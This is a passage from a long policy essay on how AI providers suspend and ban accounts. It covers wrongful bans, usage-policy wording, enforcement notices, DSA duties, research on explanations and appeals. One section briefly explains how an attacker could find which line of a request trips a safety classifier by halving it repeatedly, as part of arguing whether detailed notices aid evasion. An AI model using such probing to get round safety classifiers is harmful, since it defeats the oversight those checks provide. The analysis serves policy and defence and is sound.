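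Content classifiers are therefore little use in enforcing these rules. A provider has to rely on signs such as network addresses, payment cards and login patterns, and honest users often show the same signs as cheats. A family may pay for several accounts with one card. A traveller or a bank employee may use a VPN, which hides the user's real location. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) reports that around 2 November 2026 OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could share a device or a payment card. Such a limit catches people who run accounts in bulk, but it can also catch a large household.

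An account can also be suspended because its user appears to be underage. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* explains that the company disables accounts that show signs of a user under 18, then emails a link to an outside age-verification service and reinstates anyone who passes. A primary school teacher who keeps asking for help with fractions could in principle lose access this way. Suspending the account before checking is easier to defend here than for most other violations, because the user can correct a mistake with a quick age check.

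Anthropic also asks some users to prove their identity. A spokesperson said in April that this applied to a small number of cases where activity suggested fraud or abuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). The company now also describes the checks as part of routine security and compliance work.

### From "learn" to "suspect"

In its June 2024 usage policy, Anthropic reserved the right to throttle, suspend or terminate access "if we learn that you have violated" the policy. *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, shows the same wording in April 2026. The version that took effect on 12 November changed the condition to "if we suspect that you may have violated" the policy.

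Under the old wording, a user who had broken no rule could argue that the sentence gave Anthropic no right to suspend her, because nobody can learn something that is false. Under the new wording, Anthropic needs only to suspect a possible violation. In the middle one of the invented score bands from the threshold example, 24% of conversations broke a rule. A provider could fairly say that it suspected every user in that band, though about three-quarters of them had done nothing wrong.

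The change may be smaller in practice than it looks. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Terms* records an earlier clause that already let the company suspend access without notice if "we reasonably believe" that a customer had violated its terms or policy. A classifier's score is not proof of a violation, so "suspect" describes it more accurately than "learn" did. Suspicion is also enough to justify a warning, and the new sentence adds warnings and limits to the list of possible measures, an addition that ConductAtlas (2026) noted in part when it recorded the change.

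One standard, "suspect", now covers everything from a warning to permanent closure. Unlike "reasonably believe", it does not on its face require grounds that an outsider could examine. Anthropic could address this by keeping the new wording for warnings, limits and short suspensions, and promising that a reviewer will confirm a violation before a permanent closure.

The change also makes the wrongful-ban rate harder to measure, because nearly every ban is justified under a literal reading of a policy that allows bans on suspicion. To get a useful figure, an auditor has to compare what the user did with the rules on conduct and ignore the enforcement clause.

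### Mistakes that companies have admitted

On 5 June 2026 OpenAI suspended some accounts by mistake. IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) preserves the company's status updates. OpenAI began investigating at 1:26 pm, and just under two hours later it wrote that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". It marked the incident as resolved at 4:09 pm, but at 9:19 pm it was still finding more affected users and repairing their subscriptions and credits. According to the closing note in Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026), the users had regained access and received an email. OpenAI's updates don't give the cause or the number of accounts.

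On 28 November 2026 a developer posted a screenshot of his disabled Google account, and millions of people saw his complaint. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports his claim that Google's AI coding tool, Antigravity, had required an identity check and that he lost the account while trying to complete it. Google restored the account within a day, called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and said it had nothing to do with AI usage. The company blamed automated systems that look for signs of account hijacking or abuse.

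But Google's notice had told the developer that his account appeared to be one of several used to violate Google's policies, and that a bot might have created it (Faisal, 2026, *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake*). The notice treated him as the offender, not as the victim of a hijacking. He later said that activating a trial after a long period of inactivity had set off the fraud detection. If so, Google was not enforcing an AI usage policy, though signing up for an AI product may have helped cause the mistake.

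The evidence is more indirect in two other cases. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off Belo, a company with more than 60 Claude accounts, and restored access after 15 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that the only apparent explanation was a false positive, probably by an automated system, but quotes no statement from Anthropic. In a case closer to the security engineer's, 机器之心 reports that OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works). Eleven days later OpenAI restored the account, apologised and told the researcher that it had never prohibited reverse engineering.

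Google also reversed many bans in early 2026 without calling them errors. It had cut developers off from Antigravity for connecting it to third-party tools, but staff later announced a "system-wide automated unban for all affected accounts" in the forum thread *Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity*. Several people in the thread accepted that they had broken the terms, though some had not known they were doing so. One user, who was working for a conservation non-profit, lost access even though they had corrected the offending setting the evening before.

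### Suspensions that users dispute

Users complained on 25 June 2026 that OpenAI had banned them, but the company reported only a subscription error that day, on a status page titled *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026). The page listed login among the affected components, so some users may have mistaken a billing fault for a ban. OpenAI may also have described the problem too narrowly.

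Users also dispute how complete the repair of 5 June was. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (2026), a thread in OpenAI's forum, a user claims that the company restored everyone except those who had already appealed and lost. OpenAI's support staff replied that the company had banned this user's account a day before the "mass suspension event" and that specialists had reviewed it by hand. If so, the ban was separate from that event. But staff first dated the event 5 July, a month after the incident on the status page, which makes their explanation harder to assess.

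Reports of another wave of suspensions began on 7 November. The reports, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) described as unverified, covered free API accounts, shared team accounts and Pro subscriptions costing $200 a month. Most of the users said they had received no email. 金融界's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026) reports that one Pro subscriber belonged to an OpenAI access programme for security work and logged in with a physical security key. He guessed that using VPN servers in different regions might have caused the ban. If his story is accurate, vetting for security work did not protect him from suspension on other grounds.

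Many of these bans may have been correct. 机器之心 found that complaints clustered among people who had resold free API credits, shared accounts, or used software that turned a subscription to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, into an API for others. OpenAI's help centre lists improper sharing of accounts and keys as a reason for suspension. Other complaints came from users with student accounts or accounts from cheaper regions such as Turkey and Egypt, and some people said no one else had used their accounts. The new limits on devices and cards, and the upcoming November policy requiring approval for intermediaries, are consistent with a crackdown on resellers. But OpenAI had not announced a crackdown, explained the bans or published a total by 8 November, according to 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how many accounts it closed by mistake.

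One of the two groups that complained about Claude in October was users in Russia, who reported losing their accounts from 1 October (The Moscow Times, *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов*, 2026). Russia is not on Anthropic's list of supported countries, so these bans have a clear basis in the company's rules, even for the user who said he had paid $200 a month for over a year.

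Users in the second group say they live elsewhere. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that users lost access immediately after uploading Russian passports for an identity check. One lived in New Zealand, where Anthropic supports Claude, and others lived in Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic's published rules restrict access by location and do not mention citizenship. The company had not commented on the complaints.

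If Anthropic banned these people for their passports, it enforced a rule that it had not published. But the bans may have other explanations. Anthropic's stated ground is *creating* an account from an unsupported location, so someone who signed up in Moscow and later moved to Auckland could still be banned on that ground. And if Anthropic mainly checks the identity of people whose activity already looks suspicious, many checks will be followed by bans, whatever passport the person holds. The user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic cited "a large number of signals" and said its team had reviewed them, but Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that nobody has independently authenticated the letter. Some holders of Chinese passports passed the check, although China is also unsupported. Comparing bans among Russian passport holders with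 bans among other people who showed similar signals would help show whether passports were the reason, but only Anthropic has those records.

### Meta's wrongful bans

Social media companies have made similar mistakes on a larger scale. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion over alleged fraud and deception. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals.

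Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also said that older tools had banned the five accounts The New York Times had asked about. Tools that make 13% fewer mistakes could still remove more accounts by mistake than staff did if they review many more accounts. Meta's figure also doesn't measure how severe the mistakes were or whether they affected the same people repeatedly. Meta restored one influencer's account, banned it again days later over copyright, and then restored it once more.

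In another case, Meta deleted the accounts of a woman who had run a community group for 17 years, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over her accounts. AI providers face this problem too, because whoever steals a developer's API key can send prohibited requests in the developer's name. Even if a classifier labels all of those requests correctly, the provider would be wrong to ban the developer.

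When a provider suspects a takeover, it should lock the account until the owner proves who she is, and record no violation against her in the meantime. Google is moving partly in this direction. After its November mistake, it promised to expand text-message verification so that more people could lift a suspension themselves. It is also working to reduce false positives, according to IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026). A text message is weak protection if the thief also controls the phone number, so accounts whose owners have a lot to lose need a stronger check.

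### One error, many accounts

An automated system can apply a mistake to every matching account within minutes, while a moderator who misreads a rule makes mistakes one account at a time and a colleague may soon notice. Examples of automated mistakes include OpenAI's June suspensions and the bug that briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful content removals in late 2025.

Before letting a new rule suspend anyone, a provider can run it on a trial basis and have people check some of the accounts it selects. Suppose the rule would suspend 2,000 accounts and reviewers check 50 at random. If 10% of the suspensions would be wrong, the chance that the sample contains no mistakes is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If only 1% would be wrong, that chance is about 60%, so a sample this small can easily miss a low error rate.

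Some faults appear only after launch, or come from a software failure that no reviewer could have seen in a trial. To limit the harm from these, the provider can cap how many accounts the system may suspend in an hour without a person's approval. Fraudsters open accounts by the thousand, so a cap alone would leave most of those accounts active. The system could slow down the remaining flagged accounts until a person decides, which would make the fraud less profitable but also slow down some honest users.

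The provider also has to be able to reverse mistaken suspensions. If it records which version of which rule led to each suspension, staff can find everyone affected by a faulty rule. They should reverse all of these suspensions, whether or not the user has appealed, and remove the violation from the account's history so that it doesn't count towards a later ban. OpenAI was still finding affected users hours after it had marked the June incident as resolved. Google's automated unban shows that a provider can reverse decisions in bulk.

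### Bans that spread

Belo's employees all lost access at once because Anthropic acted against the organisation. Suppose each of 60 employees has a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of triggering a wrongful suspension in a given year, and any one suspension shuts out everybody. Each employee then has about a 5.8% chance of being locked out (1 − 0.999^60), nearly sixty times the risk on a separate account. Even when the violation is real, one employee may have committed it without the other 59 knowing.

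A provider should usually suspend the individual member first, and the organisation only when its administrators are involved or fail to act. Anthropic already distinguishes between the two, since its help page describes users whose own accounts are in good standing but whose organisation is on hold. OpenAI accepts stable user identifiers from API customers, which allow the same distinction.

Bans can also spread between products. When Google restricted Antigravity users in February 2026, the tool's head said that only Antigravity access was affected. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that some users said they had also lost Gemini CLI, another Google coding tool, and that one posted a notice that his whole Google account had been disabled. The notice cited a policy violation but did not link it to Antigravity. In November another developer claimed that a freeze on his Google Payments account had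 stopped his advertising income and then led to his YouTube channel being suspended from the programme that pays creators. He did not say that the freeze was related to AI use.

*Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* (Sharma, 2026) reported on 1 December that Google had rewritten Antigravity's terms. Users who violate them may now lose access to Antigravity, and can appeal, but the violation will have "no impact on your broader Google account". This is a good safeguard against suspensions spreading to the rest of a Google account, as users described in February. It would not have helped the developer in November, because Google's security systems disabled his account and nobody had accused him of breaking Antigravity's terms. To protect people like him, Google would also have to limit what a security flag can shut down, for example by blocking new payments and logins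 from unknown devices while leaving email readable on a device the owner has used for years.

Some bans should extend beyond the account or product where the violation occurred. A stolen card is a reason to stop every purchase made with it, and closing one account of a person who is planning violence achieves little if another stays open, as OpenAI found after Tumbler Ridge. How far a ban extends should depend on the seriousness of the violation and the strength of the evidence. A ban for connecting a coding tool to the wrong software need not extend beyond that tool.

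### Data and money

Some users who complained in November said they had lost access to years of chats and saved memories. A consultant who keeps client notes in ChatGPT could lose work she has already been paid for, even if OpenAI later reverses the ban.

Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data or delete their accounts, though it may restrict what they can export depending on the violation. Restricting exports is sensible when the stored material is dangerous or illegal, but harder to justify when someone signed up from an unsupported country. According to Meduza, one user lost access after uploading a Russian passport and his appeal failed, but he wrote on X that he could still export his chats.

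Exporting an account's data does not restore a working system. Belo's staff relied on their conversation histories, integrations and skills, which are reusable instructions for Claude. Such a company needs its own copies of its instructions and files, and a second provider it can switch to. The AI provider can help by giving business customers a few days' notice when a violation poses no immediate danger, and by keeping data intact until the appeal period ends. In its November notice, Google gave 24 October 2027 as the earliest date it would consider deleting the account, which left the owner almost eleven months.

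Restoring a login does not necessarily restore a subscription. OpenAI had to fix subscriptions and credits after the June suspensions. The Claude user in New Zealand said Anthropic charged him two days before it banned him. A provider could pause billing as soon as it suspends an account, then add the lost days to the subscription if the suspension was a mistake. If it closes the account permanently without confirming a violation, it has little reason to keep the payment for the unused time.

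## Telling users what was done and why

When Google wrongly disabled a developer's account in November 2026, it told him in the notice that the account was linked to others used to break its policies. That gave him something specific to deny. A user who is told only that she has broken the terms has to guess what she is accused of before she can contest it.

### What a useful notice contains

A notice should cover the act taken, the rule behind it, the content or conduct that the provider relied on, whether a machine decided, and how to contest the decision. Suppose a classifier blocks the security engineer's exploit request. She might see only the category "cyber". A fuller notice, invented here, could read:

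> On 3 December at 14:10 we blocked one reply. Your account is unaffected, and this block will not count towards a suspension. You asked for working exploit code, which we block for everyone who lacks approval for security work. The block does not mean that you broke our usage policy. We used a classifier to make this decision, and no person has reviewed it. You can ask for a review or apply for approval.

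This takes no extra investigation, because the provider already knows all of it when the system acts. Without the sentence about the usage policy, a block can read like an accusation, as the message Anthropic sent Helton did.

Identifying the content that triggered enforcement matters most to a user who has sent hundreds of messages. The user may not even have written that content, since classifiers can read files and search results as well as prompts. If a ban rests on a pattern across many conversations, the provider can give the dates, describe the pattern and show a few examples. It should show quoted messages only after the user logs in, because a family member might read an email that repeats what the user told a chatbot about self-harm.

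"Automated" can mean that a machine found the content and a person judged it, or that a machine did both. The provider should tell the user which happened, because a user who knows that nobody has looked at her case has a good reason to ask for a review. The provider should also avoid having a model write a plausible reason afterwards, since the explanation may not match what caused the decision. The provider can truthfully report which classifier flagged which message.

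A one-line message on the screen is enough for most blocks, but a ban should come with a full written statement that includes how long the ban lasts and what happens to the user's data and subscription.

When a company builds a product on somebody else's model, the person who typed the message may never see the notice. If a passenger's question to a travel firm's help bot leads to a warning, the warning goes to the firm. The firm needs to know which requests were involved to act on the warning, and the passenger will learn the reason only if the firm passes it on.

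### What providers promise

After acting on a user's content or activity, OpenAI "may notify you with details and reasons". It seems to expect most banned users to get an email, because it tells them to appeal through the link in it. It directs users who have lost access but received no email to contact support by chat. The published grounds are broad and include "Deceptive behavior and scams" and "Other inappropriate or illegal content".

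For milder cases, OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as a chance to change course before a restriction or a ban. It advises users to reread the policies and avoid prompts that may produce prohibited content. That advice is reasonable for someone who knows which prompt caused the warning, but the engineer believes all her requests were permitted, so she would not know what to change.

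After a user logs in, Anthropic shows a screen listing any of their organisations that are on hold for "unusual activity". On the help page that describes this screen and the company's warnings, Anthropic does not promise that a warning or ban notice will identify the rule or message involved.

How Google notifies users varies by product. The *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says Google notifies people in the product, by email, or both once it has confirmed a violation. For developers, *Abuse monitoring* says Google may email them to understand how they are using the Gemini API and help them comply. Emailing before imposing a penalty is sensible because developers can supply facts that their traffic doesn't show. *Your account is disabled* says people who lose access to their whole Google account will see an explanation when they try to sign in.

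In its Copilot terms, Microsoft (2025) reserves the right to limit, suspend or revoke access "at any time and without notice", unless the law prohibits it. Users who think losing access was a mistake can submit a form explaining what Microsoft got wrong and why, but this may be difficult if Microsoft hasn't told them what it thinks they did.

| Product | How the user finds out | Explanation promised | How to object |
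|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Usually email, though notice is optional | "Details and reasons", if OpenAI notifies | Link in the email, or a web form |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Warning, or a screen after login | No detail specified | Form after login; email for warnings |
| Gemini (Google) | In the product, by email or both | No detail specified | Link in a restriction notice |
| Gemini API (Google) | Possibly email | No detail specified | Link, for suspensions and closures |
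| Google Account (Google) | At sign-in; email or text "in some cases" | An explanation | Appeal at sign-in |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Notice not guaranteed | None guaranteed | Web form |

Google's general terms commit it to more than its Gemini pages do. In the version recorded by ConductAtlas, Google promises "advance notice when reasonably possible", a description of the reason and a chance to clarify the problem before it acts. If Google applied this consistently to Gemini, a developer with an innocent explanation could give it before his product stopped working.

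A company's written promises are also a poor guide to what users receive. Microsoft's terms allow it to act without notice, but its *Appeals* describes enforcement notices with appeal instructions for eligible users.

Some users of Google's products say their notices were too vague to answer. In the forum thread *Gemini Access Blocked for “Policy Violation”*, a developer quotes a message about a "Critical problem with your Gemini usage" that named no specific conduct. Another, in *Paid Tier 3 Gemini API User Suspended for “Hijacked Resources”*, says his email mentioned abusive activity, hijacked resources and a possibly compromised project. He couldn't tell whether the cause was his proxy, his server's network address or the number of requests he sent at once. A developer who doesn't know the cause can't tell whether to change his keys, as he should after a hijacking, or remove a proxy that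 breaks the rules.

A third user, in *My Google Cloud access has been completely restricted after using Gemini API*, reports receiving no warning and no clear explanation. In *why i have been blacked by using copilote*, Singh (2026) asked on Microsoft's forum what had triggered a block on Copilot. A month later, a Microsoft employee replied, listing possible causes and suggesting a search for an email, including in the junk folder.

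These accounts come from one side, and some of the writers may have missed a message or left out part of it. These accounts can't show how often notices are vague. But the complaints are believable, because a vague notice would satisfy most of the promises in the table.

### Restrictions that users may not notice

Users discover a ban when they can't log in, but they may mistake other restrictions for the product's ordinary behaviour. A provider can send a request to a weaker model, add hidden instructions that steer the answer, make the filters on an account more sensitive, or slow the service down. The user may think the model is temporarily performing worse than usual, and she may also rely on an answer she would have checked more carefully had she known where it came from.

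Anthropic now shows users when a Fable conversation moves to another Claude model, but it first applied its limits on frontier AI development without telling users. OpenAI faced similar complaints in September 2025, when it began testing a system that moved emotionally sensitive conversations to a different model partway through. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT would identify the active model if asked, but people who did not suspect a switch had no reason to ask.

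Microsoft reserves the right to limit Copilot's speed or performance "as we think necessary". The clause could cover slowdowns due to heavy demand as well as penalties, so a user whose Copilot is slow can't tell which is the cause. For the Gemini API, Google lists temporary usage limits among the measures it may take, but promises an appeal link only when it contacts someone about a suspension or closure.

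An enforcement action can also look like a technical fault. In *Google AI Pro subscriber* (2026), a user reports that one coding tool, Gemini CLI, showed a message that Google had disabled the service for a violation of its terms. He says Antigravity showed only an unexpected problem with setting up his account and a suggestion to try again later. Antigravity may have had a real fault. But if the same suspension caused both messages, someone who used only Antigravity could have spent days reinstalling software.

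When the system switches to another model, a label beside the answer would be enough, giving the model's name and whether a safety check caused the change. An email for every switch would soon become a nuisance. If a filter stays stricter for weeks, the user should also be able to see when the stricter filtering will end, as she would with a suspension.

### What the DSA requires

In the EU's Digital Services Act, Article 14 covers what users learn about enforcement from the published terms, and Article 17 covers the notice a user gets after a decision about them.

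Under Article 14, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, a provider must state in its terms any restrictions on the information that users supply. The terms must describe, in plain and unambiguous language, the procedures and tools used for moderation, including algorithms and human review. The provider must also tell users about significant changes to the terms and enforce its restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard for rights such as freedom of expression.

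Anthropic's filter against reproducing existing text would be an awkward case where Article 14 applies, because explaining it on a help page may not be enough. A safety margin that blocks permitted requests would also be awkward, although a provider could probably comply by describing the margin in general terms.

Article 17 requires the statement of reasons. It covers removing, hiding or demoting a user's content, restricting payments, suspending all or part of the service, and suspending or closing an account. The statement has to include:

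- what the provider did, and where relevant for how long and in which territory
- the facts and circumstances it relied on, including whether somebody reported the content
- whether it used automation to find the content or to make the decision
- the law or contract term involved, and why the content breaks it
- how the user can seek redress

The user must get all this by the day the restriction starts, if the service has her electronic contact details. The explanation must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances" and must let her use her right to object effectively. A notice that gives only "policy violation" as the reason would be hard to defend under that standard. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, argues in a complaint against YouTube that a statement must address the particular case and identify the disputed aspect of the content.

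Article 17 applies only when a service acts because the user's information is illegal or breaks its terms. If an AI provider bans someone for paying with a stolen card or signing up from an unsupported country, the ban probably falls outside Article 17. A block from a safety margin may fall outside it too, because the provider isn't alleging that the request broke a rule. The more carefully a provider separates that margin from its policy, the weaker the case that it owes users a statement of reasons for these blocks.

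Even social media platforms with a clear legal duty to give users reasons for restrictions often send incomplete statements. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compared audits of 21 very large platforms and two search engines. Negative opinions on the basic duty to give reasons fell from 26% to 5% in a year, but many statements lacked legal references, information about automation or ways to seek redress, and they often came late. Auditors recommended using standard templates and sending the statement when the restriction is imposed. A template helps with the missing fields, but someone still has to add the facts of each case to make the explanation specific.

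### Which parts of a chatbot the DSA covers

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a class for search services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, such as assessing risks to minors and fundamental rights. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports about 185.6 million average monthly recipients for ChatGPT search in the six months to 30 September, about four times the threshold.

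The designation requires very large search engines to provide a short summary of their terms, including the available remedies, and to publish the terms in the official languages of every EU country where they offer the service. But it does not settle whether a banned ChatGPT user is entitled to a statement of reasons. Article 14 applies to all intermediary services, including search engines, while Article 17 applies only to hosting services, which store information provided by users at their request. The DSA does not specify whether a search engine is a hosting service.

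Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that search engines are hosting services under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). They point out that search engines keep queries to personalise results, and that several provisions of the DSA treat search engines and online platforms together. They acknowledge that scholars have not reached a consensus.

Whether the chat itself counts as a hosting service is also disputed. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2023 argument by Hacker and colleagues that a model like ChatGPT is not a hosting service because the model, not the user, produces the text. An EU court had already held that a host can lose its special legal position by promoting users' content, and generating content involves a company more deeply than promoting it.

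Lorente and Gardhouse agree that answers do not count as hosted content, but they think prompts do. The user writes the prompt, and ChatGPT has to store it to continue the conversation and show her the history. The argument is weakest on whether she *requests* storage when she only wants an answer. They reply that the request is implicit, and that the DSA requires a "direct request" only for making information public. Their argument is easier to accept for a chat that someone returns to for months than for a temporary chat, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days.

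Custom GPTs are the clearest case. Their builders upload instructions and files expecting OpenAI to store them until deletion, and many of the GPTs are open to any registered user. On this reading, a builder whose GPT is removed from the store should get a statement of reasons. A user banned for her prompts should get one too, if prompts are hosted information. A user who only has an answer blocked has the weakest claim, because the blocked text was not hers.

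The Commission has not resolved this. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's view that ChatGPT is "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that it remains open whether the chat will ever be designated in its own right. They see a case for treating the chat as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its assessment of risks from search. This would not by itself give individual users a right to reasons.

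The answer could change if the same chatbot were part of a social network. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source says the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been integrated into social media, as Grok is. Someone who asks Grok for something in a public post on X has plainly given X a post to host, so they may have more rights than someone who types the same words into a private chat window.

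Companies currently include different services in their reports under the EU Digital Services Act. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ordinary ChatGPT conversations as well as search, GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. It also classes warnings as suspensions of the service. If a warning does count as a suspension, Article 17 of the Act could require a full statement of reasons for it, but OpenAI may just have chosen the nearest category on a reporting form.

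Anthropic reports only on "certain features of Claude.ai". In its February 2026 overview, it says the safeguards built into Claude, including classifiers that check prompts, apply to parts of the service that the DSA does not cover. It seems to count at least some ordinary chat among those parts. Microsoft gives the Microsoft Store and Minecraft Marketplace as examples of its platforms that the DSA covers.

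Even if a court decided that private chats count as hosted content, outsiders might not see the resulting notices. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, all hosting services must give users a statement of reasons, but only online platforms, which make content available to the public, must send copies to the EU's public database.

Without waiting for a ruling, a provider could send every banned user a statement that meets Article 17, whatever country they live in and whichever feature they were using. This would take more work than sending an email that names a category, mostly because a person or system has to record the facts at the time of the decision. The provider needs that record anyway if it wants to check later whether the ban was right.

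### Outside the EU

OpenAI offers additional appeal routes in the UK, Australia and Brazil for decisions that local rules cover. Britain's Online Safety Act requires services where users share content to accept complaints from people they have warned, suspended or banned over material the services consider illegal. The act applies only partly to chatbots. Australia's Online Safety Act mainly covers harmful material and complaints about it, and does less to help users find out why they lost their accounts.

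Brazil's Digital Statute for Children and Adolescents comes closer to Article 17. When a service removes material that violates children's rights, it must give the user its reasons and say whether a person or a machine identified the material. The rule covers only those removals, so it would not help the security engineer.

In the United States, no general federal law entitles a chatbot user to an explanation. Texas and Florida passed laws that require large social media platforms to explain removals, but the Supreme Court sent challenges to both back to lower courts in 2024. For most users of AI products, any right to an explanation depends on the contract, which may provide very little, as Copilot's terms do.

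### Do explanations change what people do?

The best-known evidence comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators can choose whether to explain a removal. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed a sample of 32 million posts, grouping the explanations by topic and using regression models to link them to users' later behaviour. People who received explanations had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for a provider that can't write each notice by hand.

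The study could not assign explanations at random. Moderators may make more effort with users who seem willing to learn, and communities that explain their decisions may be better run in other ways. Removals may also have fallen because some users understood the rule and others learned how to get the same material past the filter.

In a separate survey, also published in 2019, Jhaver, Appling, Gilbert and Bruckman questioned 907 Reddit users a few hours after their content was removed. Of these users, 37% did not understand why, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. This would matter to a provider even if explanations prevented no violations, because a customer who thinks a block was arbitrary may leave.

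A study with a stronger design supports warnings, at least in the short term. In an experiment on Twitter, Yildirim, Nagler, Bonneau and Tucker warned users who had posted hateful language that they could lose their accounts (*Short of Suspension*, 2021). The warnings reduced such language for a week, and messages written to appear legitimate seemed to work best. The researchers did not test whether explaining a decision already made has the same effect.

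In 2024, Jhaver, Rathi and Saha studied people who had seen an explanation addressed to someone else. Using 85.5 million posts from two Reddit communities, they found that these bystanders went on to post and interact more than similar users. Private chats have no bystanders, so an AI provider that wanted this benefit would have to publish anonymised examples of its decisions.

None of these studies tested chatbot notices, but a provider could easily do so. It could tell a random half of its blocked users only the category of violation, and show the other half the rule and the message that triggered the block. Reviewers should then check samples of both groups' later requests, because flag counts alone would make a notice look successful if users had learned from it how to avoid the classifier.

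### Do detailed reasons help abusers?

Providers worry that explaining enforcement decisions will help people evade them. An attacker who knows exactly which words caused a block can change them and try again. Fraudsters could learn which payment cards or login patterns look suspicious and avoid them when opening more accounts.

One reply to the concern that notices help attackers is that an attacker can already learn from a block. Suppose a request has 16 lines and one of them triggers the classifier on its own. The attacker can find that line in four attempts by submitting half the lines, then half of whichever group contains it, and so on. A notice that identified the line would save only those four attempts.

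But on average two of the four attempts will contain the offending line and be flagged, which makes three flags with the original. Under the three-flag limit in the earlier example, he would lose his account just as he found the answer. Withholding the explanation therefore does put people who probe the system at risk of a ban. It puts an honest programmer at the same risk, because without an explanation she also removes lines one batch at a time to discover why her debugging request failed, and her behaviour looks very much like his.

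The strength of the objection also depends on what the notice reveals. A notice can name the rule and the message without disclosing the classifier's score, the threshold or the signals that linked two accounts. For example, a provider can tell a suspected reseller that it thinks he shared a subscription between 1 and 7 November without telling him why it suspects him. If he is innocent, he can answer that accusation, whereas the Claude user in Georgia could not answer a letter that reportedly cited "a large number of signals".

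EU lawmakers accepted the objection for spammers. Article 17 requires no statement of reasons for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so providers don't have to tell spammers how to avoid the filter. The exception is reasonable for accounts opened by the thousand, but it depends on the provider identifying spammers correctly. If a classifier mistakes a small business for a spammer, the business probably won't get the explanation it is legally entitled to.

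When a block concerns biological weapons, a provider has good grounds to give less detail, because a successful second attempt could do so much harm. It could still tell the user that a biology safeguard stopped the reply, that the block is not a finding against her, and how a researcher can apply for access. Even in this area, there is a stronger case for giving details after a ban, because the provider has already withdrawn the service and a scientist who has lost her account needs to know which conversation to explain. If the police are investigating, the provider can delay the details until telling her would no longer put anyone at risk.

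## Hearing an appeal

Once a banned user knows which conversation she has to explain, she needs someone to read her explanation who can reverse the decision. An appeal is often the first time a provider receives evidence from outside the chat. The security engineer, for example, can attach the contract that authorises her test.

### Filing and waiting

To reach the appeal form, a banned Claude user must log in to the banned account. This ties each appeal to the right account, but the owner can't reach the form if a thief has changed the password. Members of a paused organisation can click "Request a review" beside its name. On the same page, Anthropic describes no way to appeal a single blocked request, so when the classifier blocks an engineer's request, the engineer can only reword it or apply for verification.

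OpenAI's backup form for people who can't open the ban email doesn't require a login, so the victim of a hijacking can still use it. She can give the dates when she thinks someone else had control, any card charges she doesn't recognise, and the steps she has taken since. But OpenAI also asks for her user ID and organisation ID, which may be hard to find after she has lost access. The email doesn't always help either. In the forum thread *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a developer says his notice had no appeal link or form, only a suggestion to contact the help centre.

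| | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Google (Antigravity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Form after login | Link in the email, or a public form | Form linked from the suspension message |
| Who decides | Safeguards team | "A human agent", according to its 2024 EU report | Not stated |
| Deadline | None | None; "as promptly as possible" | 24 to 72 hours, according to one user |
| If the appeal succeeds | Not stated | OpenAI reverses the action | Reactivation, according to the same user |

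The Google column is based on a single forum post, *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026), whose writer was still waiting after 90 hours. Anthropic warns that its replies currently take longer than normal. A passenger using the travel firm's help bot has no account with Anthropic, so she has to complain to the firm and hope that it appeals for her.

The Antigravity user found a forbidden third-party connection on his account, removed it and asked for another chance. He didn't claim that Google had made a mistake. A provider needs a way to handle such requests as well as claims of error, because a ban can be too harsh even when the violation is real.

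Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to show users who appeal the messages that led to the ban, so they may only be able to offer a general denial, which gives the reviewer little to work with. One OpenAI user with more than 30 custom GPTs complained in *Account Deactivated* (2026) that he couldn't understand the ban or correct anything without knowing what activity had led to it.

### Does a person read it?

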